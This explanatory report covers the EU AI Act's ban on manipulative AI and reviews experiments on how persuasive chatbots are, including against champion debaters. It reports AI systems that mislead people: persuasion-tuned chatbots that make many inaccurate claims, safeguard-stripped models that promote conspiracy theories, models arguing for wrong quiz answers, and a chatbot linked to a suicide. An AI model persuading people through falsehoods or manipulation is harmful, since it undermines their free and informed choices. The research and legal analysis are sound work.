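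The legislators did not add preferences. The Commission has partly achieved the same result by saying that impaired decision-making can include the forming of opinions and beliefs. But the Act's wording still requires a decision the person would not otherwise have taken. A vote or a purchase clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear that a changed answer to an opinion survey would.

### Significant harm

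The Act has no definition of "significant harm". The European Commission recognises three main types and gives an example of each:

- **Physical:** a chatbot encourages self-harm, suicide or violence against others.
- **Psychological:** a companion app uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, with possible consequences such as suicidal behaviour.
- **Financial and economic:** a chatbot offers fraudulent products that cause heavy losses.

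The victim may be someone other than the person the system influenced, such as the target of violence that a chatbot encouraged.

Bruises and temporary discomfort would normally fall below the threshold for significant harm. Lasting or irreversible harm typically exceeds it, and harm that adults could tolerate may be significant for children. Recital 29 mentions harms that build up over time in a passage on exploiting vulnerable people, and the Commission also counts cumulative effects under the manipulation ban.

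#### Small harms to many people

The Commission lists the number of people affected among the factors that make harm significant, but it says in the same passage that the individual effects should always be "material and significant". The most natural reading is that scale makes a serious harm worse but cannot turn many trivial harms into one significant harm. If a chatbot caused a million people to lose one euro each, the total loss would be large, but no individual's loss would be material.

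The Act and the Commission's guidelines give some support to a wider reading. The Act includes harm to a "group of persons", and the Commission tells authorities to consider systemic and indirect effects. The Commission also says that individual harms may combine with broader harms to society, and links this to the Act's aim of protecting democracy. If AI systems slightly influenced many voters in an election, that might count as harm to the group even if no voter had lost anything tangible. But the guidelines contain no example of this kind, and a court would have to decide for itself to read the ban this way.

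The Future of Privacy Forum points out a related gap between the manipulation ban and EU data protection law, which has special rules for automated decisions that significantly affect people. Profiling voters for political targeting could significantly affect them without causing significant harm, so it could fall under the data protection rules but outside the ban. Denemark, who is concerned with disinformation, also finds "significant harm" ambiguous.

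#### Proving the cause

Whether harm is "reasonably likely" depends on what the provider or deployer could have foreseen and whether they took suitable precautions. They are not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in his life that they could not have known about.

Krook considers this condition the main obstacle in cases involving chatbots. He discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza, which had told him that they would live together in heaven. The man's widow blamed the chatbot, but Krook thinks it would be difficult to attribute the death to it alone because the man was already in despair. His death also did not serve the company's aim of keeping its users engaged.

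Krook compares the case with that of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old. A coroner found that she died through self-harm while depressed and badly affected by material she had seen online. Recommendation systems had shown her more than 20,000 images and videos connected with depression and self-harm. Krook sees her case as showing how harm can accumulate from items that would not have been enough on their own. A British coroner's finding has no authority over how EU courts read the Act, but it is an official conclusion that automated recommendations contributed to a death.

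Krook may be too pessimistic about the standard of proof. He relies partly on a recital from Parliament's 2023 draft and asks whether someone could prove that the chatbot Eliza caused a man's death. The Commission requires only a plausible or reasonably likely link, and the ban can apply before anyone has been hurt. The Commission also lists chatbots that encourage suicide as an example of significant physical harm. An authority would not have to prove that Eliza was the only cause of the man's death if it could show that the chatbot was reasonably likely to push vulnerable users towards suicide and that the provider could have foreseen this.

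### Where persuasion stays lawful

The manipulation ban does not apply to lawful persuasion. According to the European Commission, lawful persuasion requires accurate information, openness about the system's aims and respect for the person's freedom to judge. Consent and the interests of each side also matter. A language course may use subliminal techniques if its students know about them and freely agree. A company may analyse its customers' emotions to give them better support if the customers know, but it is manipulating them if it secretly detects their emotions to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

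Recital 29 adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves. An advertiser may use AI to tailor messages to people's preferences as long as it does not use a prohibited technique. Complying with other laws, such as data protection law, makes a practice less likely to be found manipulative but does not rule it out.

The Commission also leaves some manipulative systems outside the ban because they are unlikely to cause significant harm. One is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort of quitting. Another is training software that tricks employees with fake phishing messages to teach them to recognise real ones.

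The smoking example does not fit well with the Commission's own reason for the ban, which is that people should be able to make free choices. A smoker who does not know that the chatbot is influencing him subliminally has lost some control over his decision, even if he ends up healthier. El-Sayed and colleagues would call this process harm without outcome harm, and the ban does not cover such cases.

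Covert steering with accurate information falls between the Commission's two categories. If the fund's seller hides its role but gives the woman only accurate, relevant information, the chatbot has not explained its objectives, so it does not meet the Commission's description of lawful persuasion. For the ban to apply, an authority would still have to show that the chatbot used one of the three techniques, that this appreciably impaired her decision, and that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely.

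### Who is responsible, and what they risk

The ban applies to both the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the savings example, the provider is the company that built the chatbot, and the deployer is the fund's seller, which runs it with its own instructions. The European Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts. Deployers must not bypass those safeguards. Free and open-source systems are not exempt from the ban, although the Act as a whole has exclusions for military and national-security purposes, research and development, and personal non-professional activity. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act.

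National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, enforce the ban. Member states had to designate theirs by 2 August 2025. The authorities may act on their own initiative or after a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain, even if the system has not affected them. If a case has effects beyond one country, the authority must inform the Commission and its counterparts in other member states, and the Commission can decide whether the system is prohibited. The European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the ban within the EU's own institutions.

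The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For EU institutions the maximum is €1.5 million.

A manipulative AI system that causes too little harm to fall under the ban may still break other laws. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers from misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm. The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. In political campaigns, a 2024 regulation allows advertisers to target people online only with data collected from those people and with their explicit consent. It also prohibits profiling based on special categories of personal data,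 which EU data protection law treats as particularly sensitive. These rules cover sellers, platforms and political advertisers, while the manipulation ban covers anyone who provides or deploys an AI system within the Act's scope.

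## Experiments on what makes a chatbot change opinions

The manipulation ban depends on the technique a system uses, so it matters which techniques make a chatbot persuasive. In the largest study of the question, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on adults in the United Kingdom. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 people gave 76,977 responses.

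Each participant received one political position at random from a set of 707, balanced between left and right, and explained their view of it in writing. The experiments otherwise followed the usual design, with ratings before and after a chat with a model that argued for the position, and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The team also randomised which model each participant talked to, which rhetorical strategy it followed and whether it had personal information about the participant, so that they could compare the effects of these features, or "levers", on the same scale.

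Participants received a fixed fee and could leave after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes, evidently because they found the conversations interesting enough to continue. However, a paid study is poor evidence of how many people would have such conversations outside it, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would choose long, fact-heavy political discussions with a chatbot.

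The study also relied on opinions that people reported minutes after hearing one side of an argument. Some may have changed their rating because they guessed what the researchers wanted. The control group does not remove this problem, because its members heard no argument to agree with. Comparisons between two persuasive chatbots, which make up most of the study's main results, are more reliable because both groups faced the same pressure. Experiments that measure actions instead of opinions have found a different pattern.

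### Conversations and single messages

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 6.1 points relative to the control group, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion 6.9 points and the conversation 3.6 points more. The paper reports these gains as 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5, although 2.9 is about 48 per cent of 6.1.

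The team contacted participants in the first experiment again a month later. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, which the researchers present as evidence of durable change. The supplementary tables add an awkward detail:

| | Effect straight afterwards | Effect a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 200-word message | 6.1 points | 3.0 points |

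The conversation's advantage had almost disappeared. The 95 per cent interval for the message runs from 1.5 to 4.5 points, so a modest difference could have gone undetected. Still, a campaign seeking to change opinions for more than a few weeks could not assume from this result that a chatbot would do better than a leaflet.

### The size of the model

Developers usually describe a model's scale by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations they used to train the base model. If persuasiveness grew quickly with compute, the companies with the largest computers would also own the most persuasive machines. Across all the models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that

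expected effect = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute),

where a is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 1.6 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.1.

Commercial models differ in their post-training as well as their size. To separate the two, the team gave a group of openly available models identical training in ordinary conversation. Among these, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.8 points to the shift in opinion. In the first experiment, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved opinion by 1.2 points, and the largest, with 405 billion, moved it by 8.7. Size made a large difference over that whole range, although a single tenfold increase in compute had a small effect.

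Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness. GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by 10.5 points and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1, while GPT-4o, which is probably much smaller than either, shifted them by 11.8. An earlier release of GPT-4o, from August 2024, shifted them by only 8.6. The team attributes the difference between the two releases to post-training, because both are thought to have used the same compute. In a direct comparison, the difference was 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points that the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. But OpenAI has not published the compute of either release, and the compute figures for the other commercial models are outside estimates too. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so it cannot show whether the pattern holds for current models.

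### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also post-trained models specifically for persuasion in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In reward modelling, they left the chatbot unchanged and added a second model to choose among its replies.

The second model, called a reward model, was a version of GPT-4o. The team trained it to predict how persuasive a given next reply would be at any point in a conversation, using 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved. Each time a participant in the later experiments sent a message, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies. The reward model scored each one, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

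This works only if the candidates differ. Suppose their true persuasiveness varies around an average with a standard deviation σ, in the usual bell-shaped pattern, and the reward model's scores have a correlation ρ with the truth. Picking the best-scoring of k replies then raises the expected persuasiveness of each reply by about

cₖ × ρ × σ,

where cₖ is the expected highest value among k random draws. It is about 1.6 for 12 replies and 1.9 for 20, so extra candidates soon stop helping. If a model writes nearly the same answer every time, σ is close to zero and the method gains almost nothing.

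The results fit this account. Reward modelling helped the openly available Llama models most:

| Model | Effect without reward modelling | Effect with it | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 points | 9.0 points | 51% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 9.8 | 28% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 | 12% |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 7% |
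| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 8% |

The study's headline figure of "as much as 51 per cent" is its best case, from its smallest persuasion-trained model. Averaged over the commercial models, including an experiment in which the method had no effect, the gain was 0.6 points on a base of 9.8. The researchers suggest that companies' post-training makes replies more uniform, leaving less variety to choose from. Supervised fine-tuning added 0.3 points to the Llama models, which was not statistically significant.

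With the reward model, the small Llama model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That may be right, but the small model relied on a fine-tuned GPT-4o to judge its replies and on tens of thousands of conversations in which paid participants had reported their opinions.

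### Personal information

Many people fear that an AI system will learn someone's personality or politics and find the argument that works on that person. The team tested this in three ways: putting the participant's initial rating and written reasons into the chatbot's prompt, fine-tuning models on conversations that came with personal data, and giving such data to the reward model. The last two methods also used details such as age, gender, education and party affiliation.

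Personal information added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a base of 8.5 points. No method of using it added as much as one point in any experiment. The effect is probably real but small compared with those of the other factors. It could still matter in a close election if a chatbot spoke to millions of voters.

Other studies have reported more striking results. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write short messages to suit particular personalities, political outlooks or moral values. Across seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, matched messages influenced people more than unmatched ones. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic demographic facts about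 its opponent, the odds that the opponent agreed more with it afterwards were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people who lacked such facts.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. An 81 per cent rise in odds is a different quantity from a change in percentage points. It would turn an even chance into one of about 64 per cent, and it does not measure how far anyone's opinion moved. The comparison also changes two things at once, replacing a human debater with GPT-4 and adding personal data. The interval around the estimate runs from 26 to 161 per cent, so the benefit could be much smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues instead compared the same chatbots with and without personal data, in far larger samples.

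A single written message cannot respond to its reader, so it can only be tailored with a profile. In a conversation, people reveal their objections as they go, and a chatbot can answer them without a profile. Personal data may therefore add little in a chat, because the chat already supplies the most useful information. The experiments did not test this directly, and their personal data was only a few survey answers, much less than a company might hold about someone after years of messages.

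Hackenburg and colleagues offer another explanation. They think their result supports theories in which most people respond to arguments in much the same way. Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments, so on that view even a much richer profile would not help much.

### Which arguments worked

Each chatbot followed one of eight prompts. One told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The others described strategies from research on political persuasion, such as storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views. The "information" prompt asked for plenty of facts and evidence. A "mega" prompt described all the strategies and let the model choose among them.

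The table compares each strategy with the basic prompt and shows how many factual claims the chatbots made in the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

| Prompt | Gain or loss against the basic prompt, all experiments | Same, third experiment | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.3 points | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Mega | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
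| Social norms | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |
| Basic | – | – | 4.3 |

The information prompt shifted opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for the basic prompt, which is the 27 per cent gain from prompting reported in the study's summary. Techniques that psychologists designed to reach people emotionally did no better than the basic prompt, and two did worse. Stories and careful listening are not necessarily weak in general. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may find a machine less empathetic, which would make those strategies less effective.

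### Counting claims

To find out why the information prompt worked, the team measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in each conversation. A statement such as "rents rose by 8 per cent last year" would count, while "everyone deserves a decent home" would not. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. That sample came entirely from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check does not cover the models that later made the most claims per conversation.

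Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points, and the correlation across prompts was 0.77. The interval for that correlation is very wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because each round of conversations had only eight prompts. The team also asked participants whether they had learned a lot, and found the same pattern when it used their answers instead of the number of claims.

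The researchers then estimated how much of the difference between conditions claim density could explain. A condition here is one combination of model, training, prompt and personal data. They fitted one statistical model without claim density, one with it, and one that used the best available prediction for every condition. If R² is the share of variation in opinions that a model accounts for, the estimate compares

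(R² with claims − R² without claims) / (R² of best prediction − R² without claims).

Facts explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between chatbot set-ups across all the conditions, and 75 per cent among the commercial models. These figures do not show how far facts explain why some individuals change their minds and others don't.

The link between claim density and persuasion is also partly correlational. The team assigned prompts at random, so the information prompt caused both more claims and more persuasion. But it may also have changed other things, such as the length of the replies or how expert they sounded. A decisive experiment would vary only the number of claims.

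More claims did not always persuade more. In the third experiment, the social-norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded slightly less. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and moved opinion by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 and moved it by 15.5. The gain per claim also seems to shrink as claims accumulate. The information prompt produced 17 extra claims in the third experiment, which would have added about 5 points at 0.3 points each, but they added 2.8. A claim must presumably be relevant and believable to have an effect, and a count measures neither.

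Even so, the main finding agrees with earlier research on human persuaders, in which new information shifted people's political opinions in the direction it supported, whatever they believed beforehand. It also suggests that language models have an advantage, because they can produce relevant facts on almost any subject in seconds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports later experiments with champion debaters that tested whether this makes the models more persuasive than skilled people.

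### Voters in three countries

In a study published in *Nature* at the same time, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on real elections. Some of the team, including David Rand, also worked on the levers study. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the American experiment took place two months before the 2024 presidential election. The 2,306 participants each rated the candidates, then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers instructed the chatbots to be polite, rely on facts and acknowledge the participant's views. They repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

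Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the average effect in the United States at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of which remained after a month. The chatbots had more effect on people who opposed their candidate than on supporters, perhaps partly because supporters had less room to move upwards. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. In Canada and Poland, voters on the opposing side moved by about 10 points. A related experiment in Massachusetts, on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, also produced effects of 10 points or more.

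The subject probably matters a lot here. Most Americans had strong opinions about Trump and had heard the arguments for years. Most people in Massachusetts probably hadn't thought as much about psychedelics, so a chatbot had more to tell them. This would fit the idea that chatbots persuade by informing people, although the experiments also differ in other ways.

Vargiu and Nai compare these effects with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. This comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' relative effect, because a 3-point move on a rating scale is not a 3-point change in the share of votes, and most voters pay less attention to an advertisement than a paid participant pays to a conversation. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This might have put them on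 guard, so the experiments do not necessarily overstate how much a chatbot could persuade someone who did not expect it.

Lin and colleagues classified 27 strategies that the chatbots used and found that supplying facts and evidence was among the strongest predictors of persuasion. Conversations about policy were also more persuasive than conversations about a candidate's personality. Emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less effective. Because the chatbots had instructions to be factual and chose their own tactics, this comparison could not by itself show that facts caused the persuasion. The researchers also barred some chatbots from using facts, and those became much less persuasive. This is better evidence that facts contribute to persuasion, because the researchers controlled whether the chatbots could use them.

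### Persuasion and accuracy

Persuading with facts seems to be the kind of rational persuasion that the AI Act does not ban, provided the facts are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The average score was 77, and 81 per cent of claims scored above 50, the team's threshold for calling a claim accurate.

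The most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. With the information prompt, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and from 73 to 45 per cent for Grok-3. Reward modelling lowered the share by about 2 points in the Llama models. The newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the August 2024 release, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower.

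The team then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. A statistical model used only the settings to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, and the researchers measured their actual effects. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conversations, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims in a nine-minute chat, compared with about one in an average conversation.

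Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others once the team accounted for the total number of claims. A chatbot pushed to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand says, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

The researchers directly tested how well made-up information persuades by telling the largest Llama model to use it. The model was slightly less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, but the difference could be due to chance. The test also provides little evidence about how well lies work, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

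Not every training method makes models less accurate. Supervised fine-tuning made the Llama models about 5 points more accurate and barely changed their persuasiveness. Accuracy and persuasiveness conflict when someone selects only for persuasion. A developer could in principle reward accuracy as well, but nobody in these experiments tested how much less persuasive that would make the models.

Lin and colleagues also found inaccurate claims, even though their chatbots had instructions to stay factual. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai see a risk that AI persuasion will exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. A campaign using such a chatbot might therefore spread false claims unintentionally.

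### Conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test than political positions, which usually have some true facts on both sides. Most conspiracy theories are false, and many psychologists thought that evidence could not change believers' minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory they accepted and give their reasons for accepting it. GPT-4 then answered those reasons over three rounds of conversation.

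Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average. This is a relative figure, so someone who began at 80 on the scale would end near 64. The effect had not faded two months later, whereas the political effects mostly disappeared within a month. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true. These conversations come close to the research definition of rational persuasion, since the believers received accurate evidence that addressed their own reasons.

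Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. The standard version, with safeguards, raised belief nearly as much. Participants also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory more favourably than the one that argued against it.

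A later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the new beliefs. Instructing the model to use only accurate information also greatly reduced its ability to promote a theory. But in the political experiments, false claims seemed to add nothing to persuasion. The difference probably arises because a chatbot arguing for a tax cut or a candidate can usually find enough true facts to support its side, whereas one arguing for a false theory soon needs false claims. A rule requiring chatbots to be truthful would therefore hinder someone spreading a fabricated story much more than someone arguing one side of an ordinary political question.

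## Experiments that set models against skilled human persuaders

People have always faced skilled human persuaders, so a chatbot that changes opinions is a new problem mainly if it does so better, more cheaply or on a larger scale. Researchers have tested whether chatbots persuade better by giving models and people the same task.

### Comparisons before 2026

Early comparisons mostly found little difference between AI and human persuaders. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI persuaded about as well as people overall. The AI communicators included virtual assistants and robot journalists, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

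In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) included only experiments that compared a language model directly with people. They found seven such studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 results. The pooled effect, measured as Hedges' g (Trappey's effect size, d, corrected for small samples), was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the models led by half a point, and the interval runs from about one point behind people to about two points ahead.

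The 12 results varied widely. I², the share of the variation between results that sampling chance does not explain, was 76 per cent. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain this variation by the model, the subject, and whether participants had a conversation or read a single message. None of these factors was statistically significant by itself. Together they explained 82 per cent of the variation between studies, and the models did better in conversation. But this analysis estimated six quantities from 12 results, and in it the GPT-3 family came out as more persuasive than the GPT-4 family, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the analysis may overfit, meaning that it fits chance features of these 12 results.

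Whether a model matches human persuaders also depends on who those humans are. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg and Ibrahim objected that earlier political comparisons took their human messages from non-experts on crowdsourcing sites, whose writing can be poor. Their team compared GPT-4's messages with those of human persuasion experts in a test on 4,955 participants. The model rivalled the experts and beat them on some issues.

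Many of the human persuaders in older experiments also had no reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave human persuaders a financial incentive in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. While they decided, a persuader in a live chat argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which could be right or wrong. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

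Quiz takers followed the advice of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, 67.5 per cent of the time and that of human persuaders 59.9 per cent of the time. Claude's lead was 3.5 points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of the answers right, while those Claude tried to mislead got 55 per cent right. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not differ significantly from the human persuaders overall, though it misled people more often than they did. That comparison is weaker because the human figures came from the earlier experiment with Claude.

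Claude's initial lead of about 13 points also shrank by about one point per question, while the human persuaders' success stayed level. The decline came mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed Claude less often afterwards (60.5 per cent of the time instead of 72.6), apparently because they had learned not to trust it.

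### Laypeople, champion debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) sought stronger human opponents for AI in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, later revised as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the team, which overlaps with that of the levers study, ran three experiments on political opinions and a fourth on donations to charity.

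The three opinion experiments followed the usual design, with ten positions on UK policy. A website randomly matched each participant with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, a non-political chatbot. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The conversations ran for up to ten turns and typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all using the information prompt that had worked best in the levers study.

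There were five groups of human persuaders, one of which was a second attempt by people from another:

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
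| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the 56 | £30 | A further 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The random laypeople came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The team chose the selected laypeople through a four-round tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which ten positions everyone would argue, so they could choose ones that suited them. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

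All of them had a financial incentive to try. The best four in each group except the random laypeople won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus averaging £8 to £10 per conversation, which rose with their success relative to the AI.

In the table, the AI's lead over each of the first four groups is based on its average across all three experiments, about 12.9 points. Its lead over the coached debaters is based only on its result in their experiment, which was a little better than that average. On that stricter basis, its lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points, not 4.6.

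Skill made some difference among the humans. Selected laypeople moved opinion 2.5 points more than random ones, though they also had higher pay and larger prizes. The champion debaters beat the selected laypeople by only about one point, and the canvassers did not beat them at all. The canvassers' result suggests that the task did not reward charm or long experience with strangers.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, because averages could hide a few people who match the AI. None of the 318 estimates reached the AI's average, and the highest, 9.9 points, was 4.0 points below it. Most persuaders held between about 8 and 25 conversations, too few to measure one person's skill well, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average of the person's group. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 appeared significantly better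 than the AI, fewer than expected by chance. The results cannot rule out one exceptional persuader, but they make it unlikely that many debaters matched the AI.

The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position and among those who knew less about the subject. Like the results on voters, this fits the idea that chatbots persuade mainly by informing people.

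### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

The second experiment tried to close the gap from both sides. To help the debaters, the team gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the participant, and look up what the AI would have said in their place.

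Afterwards, the human persuaders wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, a rise of 54 per cent. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the improvement may be due to chance. They had learned to imitate the AI a little, but typing in real time limits how closely a person can do so.

The team handicapped the AI by making its replies shorter and slower. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and started replying in under a second. The restricted AI had to average about 51 words and 92 seconds per message. The software varied the delay by drawing each waiting time from a bell-shaped distribution around the target.

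Length was harder to control, because models follow instructions about word counts only loosely. The team therefore reset the instruction every day, using

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished. Suppose E is 51 and the model has averaged 60 words over the first 40 per cent of conversations. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which brings the overall average back to 51 if the model complies. In the end the restricted AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds.

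When its pace was restricted, the AI tied with the coached debaters: the difference was 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI in the same experiment moved opinion 4.2 points more than the restricted one. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 without the restriction to about 12 with it.

Participants' ratings of their partner are consistent with this. On 0–100 scales, they rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned about 12 points less from it. They rated it only 6 or 7 points lower on how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation, and they found it more human.

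Random assignment makes this the best evidence so far that the AI's lead comes from producing so much text so quickly. But the restriction made the messages both shorter and slower, so it is unclear which mattered more. The restricted AI was also still prompted to give plenty of facts, which suits long replies. With instructions designed for 50-word messages, it might have beaten the debaters even at their own speed.

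The number of claims also does not easily explain the tie. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54 per cent rise, the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, while the restricted AI made 12 and was no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have persuaded people more, perhaps because the debaters chose claims to fit the conversation or put more of their argument into statements that nobody could fact-check.

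### The fit between claims and persuasion

For the first two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the average number of claims in each condition against its persuasive effect. A condition was, for example, one group of human persuaders or one way of running the AI. There were 13, and on a logarithmic scale of claims they lay close to a line of the form

effect = a + b × ln(claims).

On the fitted line, each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount of persuasion, so going from 5 claims to 10 helps as much as going from 20 to 40. The levers study had also found diminishing returns. The line accounted for 89 per cent of the variation between conditions, but only 75 per cent when the team counted only accurate claims. The researchers suggest that persuasion depends on how many claims someone makes, whether or not they are accurate.

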